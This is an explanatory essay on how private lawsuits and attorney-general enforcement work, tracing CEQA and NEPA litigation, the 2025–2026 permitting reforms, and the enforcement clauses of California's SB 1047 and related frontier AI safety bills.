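# Private lawsuits and attorney-general enforcement in AI safety bills

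## What is a private right of action, and why does the abundance movement distrust lawsuits?

A private right of action lets private people or groups, not only the government, sue over a violation of a statute. The alternative is attorney-general-only enforcement, under which only the state's chief legal officer may sue. Legislators choose one or the other, or a mixture, whenever they regulate something, and in the last few years they have had to choose for artificial intelligence too. Private parties bring most of the lawsuits that enforce American federal law. In *Litigation and Reform*, the political scientist Sean Farhang (2011) counted more than 1.6 million such lawsuits over the previous decade, about 97 percent of them litigated by private parties.

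The abundance movement, a loose group of mostly liberal writers and politicians, thinks this reliance on courts has gone badly wrong, at least for building projects. Its name comes from *Abundance*, a 2025 book in which the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson argue that procedure and litigation keep the United States from producing enough housing, rail and clean energy. How far their complaint applies to other lawsuits depends on the details of the right to sue, which vary widely.

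### The choices inside a right to sue

Legislators who decide to let private people sue must still make most of the design choices. *Private Enforcement of Statutory and Administrative Law in the United States* (Burbank, Farhang and Kritzer 2011) lists several: who has standing, who pays the costs, what damages a winner collects, whether a judge or a jury finds the facts, and what counts as proof. What a suit can do to a defendant depends mostly on four choices: who may sue, when they may sue, what they must prove, and what the court may order.

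Suppose a state requires landlords to have every apartment building's boiler inspected once a year, and one landlord skips the inspection.

Who may sue depends partly on standing, the stake in a dispute that a person must show before a court will hear the case. A tenant who sleeps above the boiler has standing and a stranger across the state ordinarily doesn't, but a legislature can let strangers sue too. *Private Enforcement at the Founding and Article II* recounts that Texas's S.B. 8 lets "any person" file claims against abortion providers, and that California responded with S.B. 1327, which lets any citizen sue gun manufacturers in some circumstances. Federal courts have less room to hear such suits because the Constitution limits standing there. A legislature can also bar the tenants from suing and let only the attorney general take the landlord to court.

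The law also determines when the tenant can sue. If it allows a suit before any harm, the tenant can ask for an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it) to keep the boiler off until an inspector has passed it. If it allows only a suit for damages, which is money for an injury that has already happened, the tenant has to wait until the boiler bursts before suing.

The tenant has to prove different things for different claims. A missed inspection is enough to show a breach of the boiler statute, though a court will usually want some threat of harm before it issues an injunction. After a burst, the tenant can also rely on tort liability, the duty under general civil law to pay for injuries one wrongfully causes. That duty exists even without a boiler statute, but the tenant has to show that the landlord was careless and that the carelessness caused the burst and the burn.

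A civil penalty goes to the state for the breach itself, whether or not anyone was hurt. Statutory damages also require no proof of loss, but they go to the plaintiff, as a fixed sum per violation. Businesses dread this remedy and plaintiffs' lawyers like it because the sums add up even when nobody is hurt. At $500 per tenant, a landlord with 200 tenants would owe $100,000 for a missed inspection.

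A different kind of suit arises if a developer wants to put up a second building, the city approves it, and a neighbor sues the city, claiming that officials never properly studied the smoke from the new boiler. The neighbor seeks no money and wants the court to cancel the approval, which makes this a suit to block. It differs from the tenant's claims because the defendant is a government body, while the developer, who may have broken no rule, bears most of the cost of waiting. Farhang insists on distinguishing court review of an agency's decision from direct enforcement against a company or landlord. The abundance writers mostly have suits like the neighbor's in mind.

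### The argument against litigation

The historian Paul Sabin, in *Public Citizens* (2021), traces the modern suit against government to the lawyers around the consumer advocate Ralph Nader in the late 1960s. After World War II, government, business and labor had shaped federal policy in partnership. Nader's circle believed that agencies had come to serve the industries they regulated, which is known as capture, or their own bureaucratic needs. Starting in 1969, Nader's investigators published scathing reports on individual agencies. Sympathetic judges had meanwhile widened access to the courts, notably in a 1965 ruling for conservationists who opposed a power plant on the Hudson River. New groups such as the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council built on those rulings, and the Ford Foundation helped fund the movement. In 1971 Nader said he wanted 5,000 public-interest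 lawyers in Washington within six years.

Sabin concludes that this criticism helped undermine public confidence in government. *Beyond “Big Government”*, a review of the book in the *Michigan Law Review*, praises the history but disputes the lesson Sabin draws from it, arguing that Nader's allies typically wanted a larger federal government and never shared Ronald Reagan's aims. That seems right about their motives, but it doesn't settle much about the legal tool they built, which anyone with a lawyer could use.

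Klein and Thompson say the country adopted "democracy by lawsuit", a phrase quoted in a summary of their book by EESI, an environmental policy institute. In an interview for 99% Invisible's *Build, Interrupted*, Klein said that environmental review exists to gather information, so that officials do not overlook some group or some harm. But the lawsuits it makes possible give leverage to anyone who wants to stop the project, for whatever reason. His example is California's labor unions, which defend the state's environmental review law because it lets them threaten developers with delay until the developers make concessions on labor. Klein is broadly pro-union but would rather pursue those concessions through labor law.

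The argument starts with how many people may sue. Fukuyama, in *An Abundance Reading List*, says all 40 million California residents have standing under the California law. Suing is cheap compared with what it costs the other side, and under the ordinary American rule each party pays its own lawyers, so a neighbor who loses does not owe the developer's legal fees. Delay is also expensive. A contractor on California's high-speed rail line told Klein that an extra year can add five percent to a project's cost. Anyone who can sue can therefore ask for something in return for dropping the case.

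Suppose a year's delay costs a developer five percent of a $200 million project, and a suit that costs $100,000 to bring holds up construction for one year. A developer who is certain to win still loses $10 million by waiting, and so gains from any settlement below that. More generally, the developer will pay up to *cT* + *pL* to end the suit, where *c* is the cost of a year's delay, *T* the number of years, *p* the chance of losing in court and *L* the loss if that happens. A weak claim makes *p* small but doesn't change *cT*. This reasoning depends on the project having to wait. If work can continue during the suit, as the landlord can keep renting after the tenant sues over a burn, *cT* shrinks to little more than legal fees and the merits matter again.

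Settling with one plaintiff does not bind the next, either. The standard illustration comes from Robert Kagan, a political scientist at Berkeley. He coined the term "adversarial legalism" for a style of government that makes policy, carries it out and settles disputes through "party-and-lawyer-dominated legal contestation" (quoted in *The Same Only Different*). In *Adversarial legalism and American government*, Kagan (1991) argued that the United States was uniquely prone to it among economically advanced democracies.

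Kagan's case is the dredging of Oakland Harbor, which the political scientists Thomas Burke and Jeb Barnes retell in an essay for the Niskanen Center. Congress authorized the work in 1986 so that the port could take bigger ships. The port first proposed dumping the mud in San Francisco Bay. After objections, it proposed a site along the coast, and an environmental group sued. The port and the federal agencies settled with environmental and fishing groups on a site ten miles out. A fishing group sued over the settlement and lost, but then another group went to state court with a different legal theory and stopped the project again. A water agency sued over a plan to use the river delta. In 1992 the port finally got permission for a plan that put some of the mud in the bay, the site it had first proposed, and the work finished in 1995. According to Kagan, no proceeding produced a definitive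 finding that any of the disposal plans was environmentally dangerous.

Kagan attributes Americans' reliance on lawsuits to the lack of anyone with the authority to settle a dispute, rather than to lawyers. Burke and Barnes conclude that Americans keep choosing lawsuits because they distrust the officials who would otherwise decide. This should worry abundance liberals, because it means a reformer who takes the lawsuits away has to supply some other authority that people will accept.

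Francis Fukuyama calls the wider problem vetocracy, a system in which so many actors can block a decision that little gets done. His leading examples in *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (The American Interest, 2013) were the government shutdown and the fight over the debt ceiling, so lawsuits are only one kind of veto. In *Why American Governments Can't Get Things Done*, he later singled out the private right of action as a cause of weak government, because it moves law enforcement into slow, costly court proceedings where the definition of a violation keeps shifting. Marc Dunkelman's *Why Nothing Works* gives a longer history. Dunkelman sees two impulses among American progressives, a Hamiltonian one that trusts government to do large things and a Jeffersonian one that spreads power to ordinary citizens, and the public-interest lawsuit belongs to the second. Conservatives have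 made the complaint too. The conservative Claremont Review of Books warned of gridlock from too many tools for challenging government projects about four years before *Abundance* came out.

Some people value lawsuits that block projects. Econlib's reviewer found Dunkelman's book and Klein and Thompson's persuasive, but they also reminded the reviewer of a homeowner named Coking, who went to court and kept her house when the state wanted the land so that the developer Donald Trump could park limousines there.

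### The case for private suits

The abundance argument depends on a competent official enforcing the law if private people do not. The legislators who wrote private suits into federal law doubted that one would. In *The Litigation State* (2010), Farhang finds this pattern in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Liberals wanted an agency that could hear job discrimination cases and issue orders, with no private suits. Conservative Republicans, whose votes the bill needed, feared how Democrats would use such an agency, so they replaced its powers with private lawsuits. Civil rights groups thought this gutted the law and insisted on adding fee shifting, which makes a losing defendant pay the winning plaintiff's lawyer.

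Private enforcement worked far better than expected. Few people sued at first, but in the first half of the 1970s the number of job discrimination cases rose from about 400 a year to about 4,000, as lawyers found that they could make a living from them. By then Richard Nixon was president, and civil rights groups saw the federal agencies as obstructive. From Nixon's arrival to the end of the century, different parties controlled Congress and the presidency 81 percent of the time, mostly with Democrats writing laws for Republican appointees to carry out. Congress added fee shifting and multiplied damages to one statute after another, and private suits under federal statutes rose from 3 per 100,000 people in 1967 to 29 in 1996. That correlation is weak evidence on its own, but the job discrimination figures make Farhang's interpretation persuasive.

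Reagan could not get the statutes repealed, so his appointees cut inspections, penalties and government lawsuits instead, but private lawyers kept suing. As part of an effort to curb private litigation, White House officials drafted a bill in 1981 that would have capped many fee awards against the federal government at about $53 an hour. Farhang judges the whole effort a total failure. This is the best evidence that private lawsuits can help a law outlast a hostile executive. Officials who believed they had a mandate from voters to deregulate saw the lawsuits as government by unelected people.

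More recent defenders of private suits add that the people a rule protects often know things an agency does not. *Private Enforcement in Administrative Courts* makes this point alongside the older worry about agency capture. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, responds directly to Klein and Thompson, arguing that public-interest suits are the last resort when government will not enforce the law. Democrats are also no longer the only party to support private suits. Burbank and Farhang (2021), in *A New (Republican) Litigation State?*, examined bills in Congress from 1989 through 2018 and found that the old party divide over such suits had broken down.

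The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Fukuyama accepts private suits in employment, where often only the victim can detect the violation, but objects to them in environmental law, where impact assessments and other tools already expose abuses. Farhang sampled 1,100 published federal appeals decisions from 1960 to 2004 and found that plaintiffs asked the court to block or revise an agency's policy in only 5 percent of them. Suits like the neighbor's are therefore a small part of private litigation under federal statutes. That count excludes suits under state law, including California's, and doesn't measure how much a single suit costs when it delays a railway.

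Private enforcement is also not necessarily strict. Burbank and colleagues point out that a well-funded agency with determined leaders can be much tougher than a private right of action with poor incentives, and that the reverse is also true. In the apartment building example, a tenant who can sue only for proven losses, and must pay a lawyer to do it, probably won't sue over a missed inspection.

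A frontier AI safety bill is a proposed law that would require frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful AI models, to write and follow plans for preventing catastrophic harm. The choice of enforcer matters because an attorney general may lack the staff or the will to catch a developer that ignores its own plan, while a broad private right to sue before a model is released could let many people delay the release.

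## How did CEQA and NEPA lawsuits come to work as a veto?

Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) at the end of 1969, and California passed its own version, the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), in 1970. NEPA requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it, and CEQA requires the same of state and local agencies. Neither law gives a neighbor the power to forbid an apartment building.

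Judges gave the laws much of their force. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that courts would hold agencies strictly to NEPA's procedures. A year later, in a case about a condominium project in Mammoth Lakes, the California Supreme Court ruled that CEQA also applied to private projects that needed a public permit, as nearly every large building in California does.

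### One apartment building in a CEQA suit

The developer from the boiler example now wants to put up a second building, with 200 homes, in a California city, and the neighbor worries about the smoke.

The city's planners first decide how much study the building needs. Some kinds of projects are exempt. If the planners expect no significant harm, they can issue a short document called a negative declaration, but a court will throw it out if an opponent has substantial evidence for a "fair argument" that the building might cause such harm. A cautious city therefore orders a full environmental impact report. Consultants write it, usually at the developer's expense, and cover traffic, noise, air quality, alternatives to the project and much else. The public comments on a draft, the city answers in writing, and the council votes to certify the report and approve the building.

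The city then files a notice of its decision, and opponents have 30 days to sue. The neighbor files a petition asking a state judge to order the city to cancel the approval. California courts let people sue in the public interest to make officials do their duty, so the neighbor doesn't have to prove that the smoke will reach their own home. Before the city approved the building, the neighbor must have objected and someone must have raised the specific complaint, but a letter is enough. Holland & Knight (2019), a law firm that represents developers, complains that a party can sue anonymously.

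The judge reads the city's record to decide whether officials followed CEQA's procedures and had substantial evidence for their conclusions, but hears no witnesses and doesn't decide whether the building is a bad idea. The substantial evidence standard favors the city on questions of fact. Omissions are riskier for the city, because a report can run to thousands of pages and still fail for leaving out one subject. In 2023 a California appeals court ruled against student housing at People's Park in Berkeley, partly because the University of California had not studied the noise that student residents might make. The legislature changed the law that year, and the state supreme court reversed the ruling in 2024, nearly three years after the university approved the project.

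If the neighbor wins, the judge orders the city to set the approval aside. The city then commissions the missing smoke study, takes comments on it and votes again. The neighbor may challenge the new study in court too. The neighbor's lawyers can also collect their fees under a California statute for suits with a broad public benefit.

A pending suit doesn't automatically stop construction. But lenders won't fund a building whose approval a judge might cancel, according to Holland & Knight's *CEQA Lawsuits Remain a Roadblock to Housing in California* (2023), and a suit that goes through appeals takes four to five years. Jennifer Hernandez (2023), the partner at the firm who produced the best-known counts of CEQA suits, estimates that filing alone delays a project by 18 to 24 months. At the five percent a year assumed earlier for a $200 million project, that delay costs $15 million to $20 million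 before a judge has found anything wrong with the report.

The developer also has a real chance of losing. Holland & Knight (2019) found that California courts sided with challengers in about half of reported appellate decisions over 15 years. When challengers won, the courts most often reversed the approval until the agency had done more study. Cases that reach a published appeal are probably closer calls than most, so the neighbor's odds at the outset may be worse than even, but they are still high enough to make a bank wary of lending.

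### NEPA has no right to sue of its own

NEPA contains no private right of action, so plaintiffs rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law that lets anyone "adversely affected or aggrieved" by a federal agency's action ask a federal court to review it. Plaintiffs must also meet the constitutional requirements for standing, so an environmental group usually names a member who hikes or fishes near the site.

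In *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a memo against the federal reform of that name, the environmental lawyer David Bookbinder (2026) describes how these cases worked until this month. Plaintiffs had six years to file and could raise any objection that anyone had made in public comments. They usually started in a federal district court and could then appeal. A judge who found the review inadequate could cancel the permit and halt work with an injunction in the meantime.

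NEPA applies only when a federal agency has a decision to make, such as whether to issue a permit, award a grant or allow the use of federal land. It therefore covers interstate pipelines, wind farms on public land and thinning projects in national forests, but not most apartment buildings. NEPA also requires less of officials than CEQA does. Once a federal agency has properly studied a project's harms, it may approve the project despite them, while a California agency must avoid or reduce significant harms where feasible.

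### How often people sue

Hernandez and colleagues collected the CEQA suits in California's courts for three periods, 2010–2012, 2013–2015 and 2019–2021, and sorted them by target. The first study, *In the Name of the Environment* by Hernandez, Friedman and DeHerrera, found that about half of the suits challenged taxpayer-funded projects with no private sponsor. Of the suits against construction, 80 percent concerned infill, meaning sites inside existing communities. Housing was the most common target, with 23 percent of suits in the first study and 25 percent in the second. These findings embarrassed CEQA's defenders, because many environmentalists want infill housing and transit built.

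The number people repeat comes from the third study, which found that opponents sued over about 48,000 approved homes in 2020 alone. Hernandez describes this as just under half of the state's housing production, while Holland & Knight's *CEQA Lawsuits Challenged Nearly 48,000 Homes in California in 2020, Study Finds* (2022) puts it at 39 percent of approved homes. The percentages probably differ because the first is a share of homes built, about 110,000 a year, and the second is a share of homes approved.

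Either way, the figure measures homes challenged in lawsuits, including some that were built. One suit against a big development adds thousands of homes to the total, even if the claim is weak. Hernandez also counts suits against local plans that allowed more than a million homes. This is an even weaker measure, because much of what a plan permits is never built. Ethan Elkind, a climate law specialist at UC Berkeley, called the firm's studies slanted and flawed, but conceded that hardly anyone had studied CEQA well.

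The main rival study is BAE Urban Economics' *CEQA in the 21st Century* (2016). The Rose Foundation, which supports community environmental groups, commissioned it, so neither side's numbers come from a disinterested party. BAE counted an average of 195 CEQA suits a year across California since 2002, with 183 in 2002 and 206 in 2015, and found no upward trend. It estimated that opponents sued over 0.7 percent of the projects that went through CEQA review without an exemption. Legal Planet's *Comprehensive New State Survey* (2017) compared that estimate with a survey of state agencies, which had similar results.

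The 0.7 percent rate is a share of projects and the figure near 40 percent is a share of homes, so both can be right. Suppose California reviews 1,000 projects and opponents sue over seven of them. If those seven have 600 homes each and the other 993 average six, the suits cover 4,200 of about 10,200 homes, or 41 percent. This example is simplified, and many real projects under review contain no homes, but people are more likely to sue over large projects than small ones.

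The choice of denominator matters even more under NEPA. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, estimated that plaintiffs sue over only 0.22 percent of NEPA decisions, a figure quoted in *Institute for Progress Post on Permitting Reform and NEPA* (2023). But most of those decisions are routine. The Center for Progressive Reform, in defending NEPA, cites some estimates that up to 98 percent avoid an environmental impact statement, the longest kind of review.

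*NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) examined 355 major transport and energy projects that completed a federal environmental study between 2010 and 2018, and found that 28 percent faced lawsuits before construction. Renewable energy projects were sued at least as often. *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, a 2025 paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, examined utility-scale projects that finished NEPA review from 2009 to 2023. Among those with full impact statements, opponents sued over nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects, and the agencies usually won.

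The 0.22 percent figure is almost useless to anyone planning a large transmission line. Bennon and Wilson's 28 percent is much closer to the risk a lender would price into a loan.

### How long the suits take, and who brings them

The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* covers decisions by federal appeals courts from 2013 through 2022. The institute, a think tank that wants faster building, counted about 39 such cases a year, 56 percent more than the annual rate from 2001 to 2015. Agencies won about 80 percent of them. On average, 4.2 years passed between the publication of the environmental document and the end of the appeal. In energy cases, agencies won 71 percent of the time and the average was 3.9 years, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). The institute's *NEPA Nightmares* found that a small set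 of national environmental groups, rather than local residents, brought most of the contentious suits against clean energy.

The four years overstate the delay that the suit caused, though advocates of reform usually count the whole period as delay. The period starts when the agency publishes its document, so it includes any time the plaintiff spent deciding to sue, and some projects went ahead while the case continued.

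The sample is also skewed because it includes only appeals. *Collecting useful data on NEPA*, a post on the environmental law professors' blog Legal Planet, points out that appeals are the second stage of a lawsuit. The sample therefore omits cases that ended in the district court because the plaintiff lost and gave up or the agency backed down. The post describes the mistake as especially surprising because lawyers at Holland & Knight had prepared the report.

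The Breakthrough Institute responded with a larger study, *The Procedural Hangover*, which covers more than 1,400 cases. The median case spent 19 months in court. Most of the suits concern forest management, so the typical NEPA defendant is the Forest Service with a thinning plan, and energy projects are a minority. Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025) judged this study better but objected that its sweeping recommendations ignored limitations it had acknowledged. Nineteen months seems the safer estimate for an ordinary case, and four years seems closer for a hard-fought one.

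### Why rare suits can have large effects

An agency doesn't know which of its decisions will end up in court, so it prepares many of them as if they will. Bennon and Wilson call this "litigation proofing". In a passage reprinted in *High Litigation Rates for Energy Projects* (2023), they argue that because judges defer to agencies on the substance of a decision, opponents attack the completeness of the study, and the agency protects itself by adding more study. White House guidance has recommended strict page limits since 1978, yet contentious reviews still grow to many thousands of pages. Bennon and Wilson suspect that the effort an agency puts into a review may depend less on the likely harm than on whether someone with money is ready to sue.

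That cost falls on projects that nobody takes to court. The threat of a suit also affects these projects in ways that are harder to see. A developer may build 80 homes where the zoning allows 200, sign a labor agreement before the hearing, or give up before applying. Elkind, who defends CEQA, acknowledges that some groups like having leverage over projects and sometimes kill them through delay.

Nobody has measured these effects well, because abandoned projects leave no court file and private bargains leave no public record. According to Joule Post, Resources for the Future found that renewable projects challenged in court took 53 months to reach operation, while the others took 38. But opponents choose which projects to sue over. A wind farm on a contested ridge would also have run into trouble with the county, the utility and the weather, so some of the 15-month difference comes from the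 site rather than the lawsuit. The comparison also leaves out the time spent on litigation proofing, which slows both groups.

Another reason for caution is that about 60 percent of the wind and solar projects sampled in Resources' *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects* finished the formal review within two years, and much of the wait had other causes. One was connecting to the grid. Joule Post reports that a typical project that came online between 2018 and 2024 started operating about four and a half years after requesting a connection.

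The evidence supports the fairly modest claim that lawsuits threaten a large share of big projects and take a year or two when filed, and that fear of them adds paperwork for everyone else. Any estimate of how many homes or megawatts the country has lost as a result is a guess.

### What the suits have caught

Defenders of both laws say that critics count only the costs. The Rose Foundation (2021) credits CEQA with making developers and public agencies change projects to cut air pollution, noise and greenhouse gas emissions, mostly without a lawsuit. NRDC's *California's Landmark Environmental Law in Action* similarly notes that the overwhelming majority of reviews are never litigated. Even Hernandez (2017), in *California Environmental Quality Act Lawsuits and California's Housing Crisis*, grants that CEQA plays a vital role in making agencies evaluate and reduce harm.

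Some suits have exposed serious omissions. In 2008 the city of Richmond approved an expansion of Chevron's refinery. Environmental groups sued, and in 2010 an appeals court agreed that the city's report had never made clear whether the new equipment would let the refinery process heavier, dirtier crude oil, which could affect people living downwind.

In 2020, Lake County, north of San Francisco, approved a luxury resort with about 1,400 homes in an area where wildfires are common. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, sued, and the state attorney general later joined the case. In 2022 a judge set the approval aside because the county lacked evidence for its conclusion that people could evacuate safely in a wildfire. Under Hernandez's method, this CEQA suit against housing would count the same as a suit over a shadow on a garden.

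These cases don't show how often a suit catches something important, and nobody has counted that either. The Oakland Harbor dispute, which involved years of litigation and no finding of danger, counts just as much. But opponents of the suits tend to miss the defenders' point that if fear of a lawsuit makes agencies write longer reports, it presumably also makes them fix some of the problems the reports describe. A reform that removes the fear will shorten some reports and leave some problems unfixed.

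### What the reforms change

Whether a lawsuit can block a project depends on the rules for who may sue, how soon they must file, how much the judge defers to officials, and what the judge may order. The federal reforms targeted these rules, while California's recent reforms left them alone and reduced the set of projects that need review.

| Reform | Who may sue | Deadline | Deference | Remedy |
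|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 130 and SB 131 (California, 2025) | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| *Seven County* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2025) | No change | No change | "Substantial deference" on what a review covers and how deeply | A flawed review need not void the approval |
| SPEED Act (U.S. House bill, 2025) | Usually only people who made specific comments in time | 150 days | Reversal only for a serious error that changed the result | Approval stays in force during corrections |
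| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (federal law, 2026) | Only people who raised the issue in comments and allege direct harm | 150 days | "Substantial deference", now by statute | Approval stays in force during corrections; no preliminary injunction for a NEPA violation alone |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 130 and SB 131 on June 30, 2025, and both took effect immediately. AB 130 exempts most infill housing from CEQA if the site is 20 acres or smaller and the project fits local plans. It also sets labor standards for the tallest buildings. This is roughly the trade Klein proposed, with the unions' terms in the statute instead of a settlement. SB 131 exempts other projects, including day-care centers, rural health clinics and some factories. If a housing project misses an exemption by a single condition, SB 131 limits the review to the effects of that condition.

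Under AB 130, the neighbor in the example could still sue, but only to argue that the building doesn't qualify for the exemption, which leaves much less to challenge than a thousand-page report does. CEQA works as it did before for projects that aren't exempt. Researchers can now compare exempt projects with similar ones that narrowly miss the exemption, which they couldn't do before.

The Supreme Court had already limited judicial review under NEPA in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal Surface Transportation Board had written an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, but the appeals court in Washington found it too narrow because the board had not fully studied the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0 on May 29, 2025,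 according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, called NEPA a "procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" and told judges to defer to agencies on the scope and content of their reviews. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision* notes that the Court also said a judge who finds a violation doesn't always have to cancel the approval while the agency corrects the problem.

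It is unclear how much the decision changed. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the old standard or announced a new one, and the Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* notes that the Supreme Court has never ruled for a NEPA challenger. The National Association of Environmental Professionals counted 32 NEPA cases decided by federal appeals courts in 2025, of which agencies won 22 outright, lost three and split six. Agencies did no better than in the decade before. But some of the 2025 rulings came before the decision, and a standard that is tougher on plaintiffs should also discourage them from filing weak cases, which would hide its effect on the win rate.

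Congress then went further. ENR's *Federal Permitting* reports that in December 2025 the House voted 221–196 to pass the SPEED Act, a bill by the Republican Bruce Westerman and the Democrat Jared Golden. The Senate wrote its own bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), with much the same rules for lawsuits. It passed the Senate 62–33 and the House 249–176, and President Trump signed it on December 3, 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). The new deadline already applies. The rule about comments covers only projects whose comment periods come after the signing, a limit the Senate added late, according to a summary by Democrats on ENR and EPW, the two committees that wrote the bill.

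The cut in the filing deadline from six years to 150 days is probably the least important of the law's four changes, though Joule Post calls it the sharpest. Bookbinder, who attacks the law's new rules on standing and remedy, says 150 days is more than enough for anyone who took part in the review, and that plaintiffs try to file as fast as they can anyway. California offers better evidence, because CEQA plaintiffs have always had only 30 days to sue, yet CEQA is the abundance movement's favorite example of a law that blocks housing. A short deadline has some value because lenders learn sooner whether a suit is coming, but it doesn't shorten the suit.

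The change of remedy matters far more, because a plaintiff who proves that a federal review was inadequate now gets a corrected review while the project continues. Lenders have little reason to wait for the outcome, so the plaintiff has little bargaining power. Opponents can still ask for an injunction under other federal statutes, but they must now show a "substantial likelihood" of winning. The law also sends NEPA cases straight to the appeals courts, though lawyers quoted in Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* doubt that this guarantees faster results.

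Critics reply that a duty means little if breaking it has no consequence. Bookbinder expects agencies to put minimal effort into reviews, because the worst that can follow is more paperwork. Writing for the environmental law group Earthjustice in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, Sambhav Sankar (2026) thinks the law makes NEPA virtually impossible to enforce, especially against officials acting in bad faith. Bookbinder also concedes that judges had already grown reluctant to cancel permits over a bad review, since the agency usually reached the same decision the second time. BAAJA therefore changes less in practice than its text suggests, but it still removes the threat that gave agencies a reason to be thorough.

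Scholars of environmental and administrative law opposed the bill in a letter to the House, *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), arguing that Congress didn't need to go so far. They pointed out that the median time to complete an impact statement had fallen to 2.2 years in 2024, 28 percent faster than in 2020. They also objected that the law creates new lawsuits. Developers can now sue to force a quick decision on a permit, and in some circumstances they can recover half or more of their construction costs from the government if it has been turning down their kind of project in bad faith.

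Congress has just made it much harder for a neighbor to stop a federal project with a lawsuit and easier for a developer to sue. Earthjustice's *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) says the law's protections for permit holders are probably meant to stop future administrations from singling out industries such as wind power. Farhang found a similar distrust of the executive behind the private suits of the civil rights era.

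## Who can enforce the frontier AI safety bills?

Legislators have mostly kept private plaintiffs from enforcing frontier AI safety bills. California's SB 1047 and SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all rely on the state attorney general to sue developers that break the safety rules. The bills differ in the remedies the attorney general can seek, whether harm must occur first, and how firmly they rule out other ways to sue.

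SB 1047 was the first of the four and the strictest. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024, and the legislature passed it that August. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, Wiener's much narrower replacement.

### What SB 1047 would have let the attorney general do

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A developer had to write and follow a safety and security protocol, test the model before release, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The bill also banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable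 risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm.

Section 22606 let the attorney general sue over any violation, such as a developer skipping a test that its own protocol required. The attorney general could ask for a civil penalty only if the violation injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty was limited to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for a later one. For a developer that spent $200 million on computing power, those limits would be $20 million and $60 million.

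The attorney general could still have asked for an injunction, because the clause on injunctions had no such condition. A judge could have ordered the developer to run the missing test, or to keep the model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk. California judges grant such orders more readily to governments than to private parties. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial*, a 1983 case about a hazardous waste site, the state supreme court held that if a government sues under a law that specifically provides for injunctions and shows that it will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut that presumption only by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm.

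The bill also allowed damages, including punitive damages under the state's usual rule, which requires malice, oppression or fraud. It did not specify who would receive the damages, although penalties went into a state law enforcement fund. It also made judgments harder to escape by voiding contracts that shifted liability to a developer's customers and requiring judges to disregard any corporate structure the developer had set up to avoid paying.

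A case would have depended largely on whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The bill listed four factors for the judge to consider: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers with similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these was conclusive, so a developer could have followed its protocol exactly and still lost if the protocol was much weaker than its competitors'.

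### How the enforcement clause changed during 2024

The bill's enforcement powers changed considerably before they reached that form. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on April 2, describes an early version in which the attorney general could seek a penalty of 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, and 30 percent for a later violation. The bill also allowed injunctions, damages for "persons aggrieved" and orders to delete the model, but only after some harm or in response to an imminent threat.

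By June the legislature had based the penalty on the cost of computing power alone, which is easier to calculate and harder to dispute. Wiener had also agreed to restructure enforcement with the Assembly Judiciary Committee, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

The same committee tightened the release ban, which had required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Staff consulted a dictionary and concluded that the word arguably required a developer only to try its best not to release the model. The amended text prohibited the release outright.

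The new enforcement clause in the July 3 draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) let the attorney general enforce every provision and gave the state Labor Commissioner a separate power to sue over the treatment of whistleblowers. The draft dropped the reference to damages for "persons aggrieved" and kept only "monetary damages". A court could order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model only if the model had hurt someone, had damaged or stolen property, or posed an imminent threat. The penalties had no such condition, so the developer that skipped a test could have owed $20 million even if the model never harmed anyone.

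Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, objected to broad enforcement before any harm occurred. In a letter to the Assembly dated July 23, Anthropic (2024) argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state might set the wrong standards and then punish companies for departing from them. The company said its senior staff had spent months drafting its safety policy, and applying the policy to a single product launch still uncovered many ambiguities. Anthropic wanted the state to act before any harm only if a company failed to write, publish or carry out a safety protocol, if it made materially false statements about one, or if a catastrophe was imminent. Otherwise, it wanted the law to hold companies responsible for catastrophes that happened, with a poor protocol counting against them in court.

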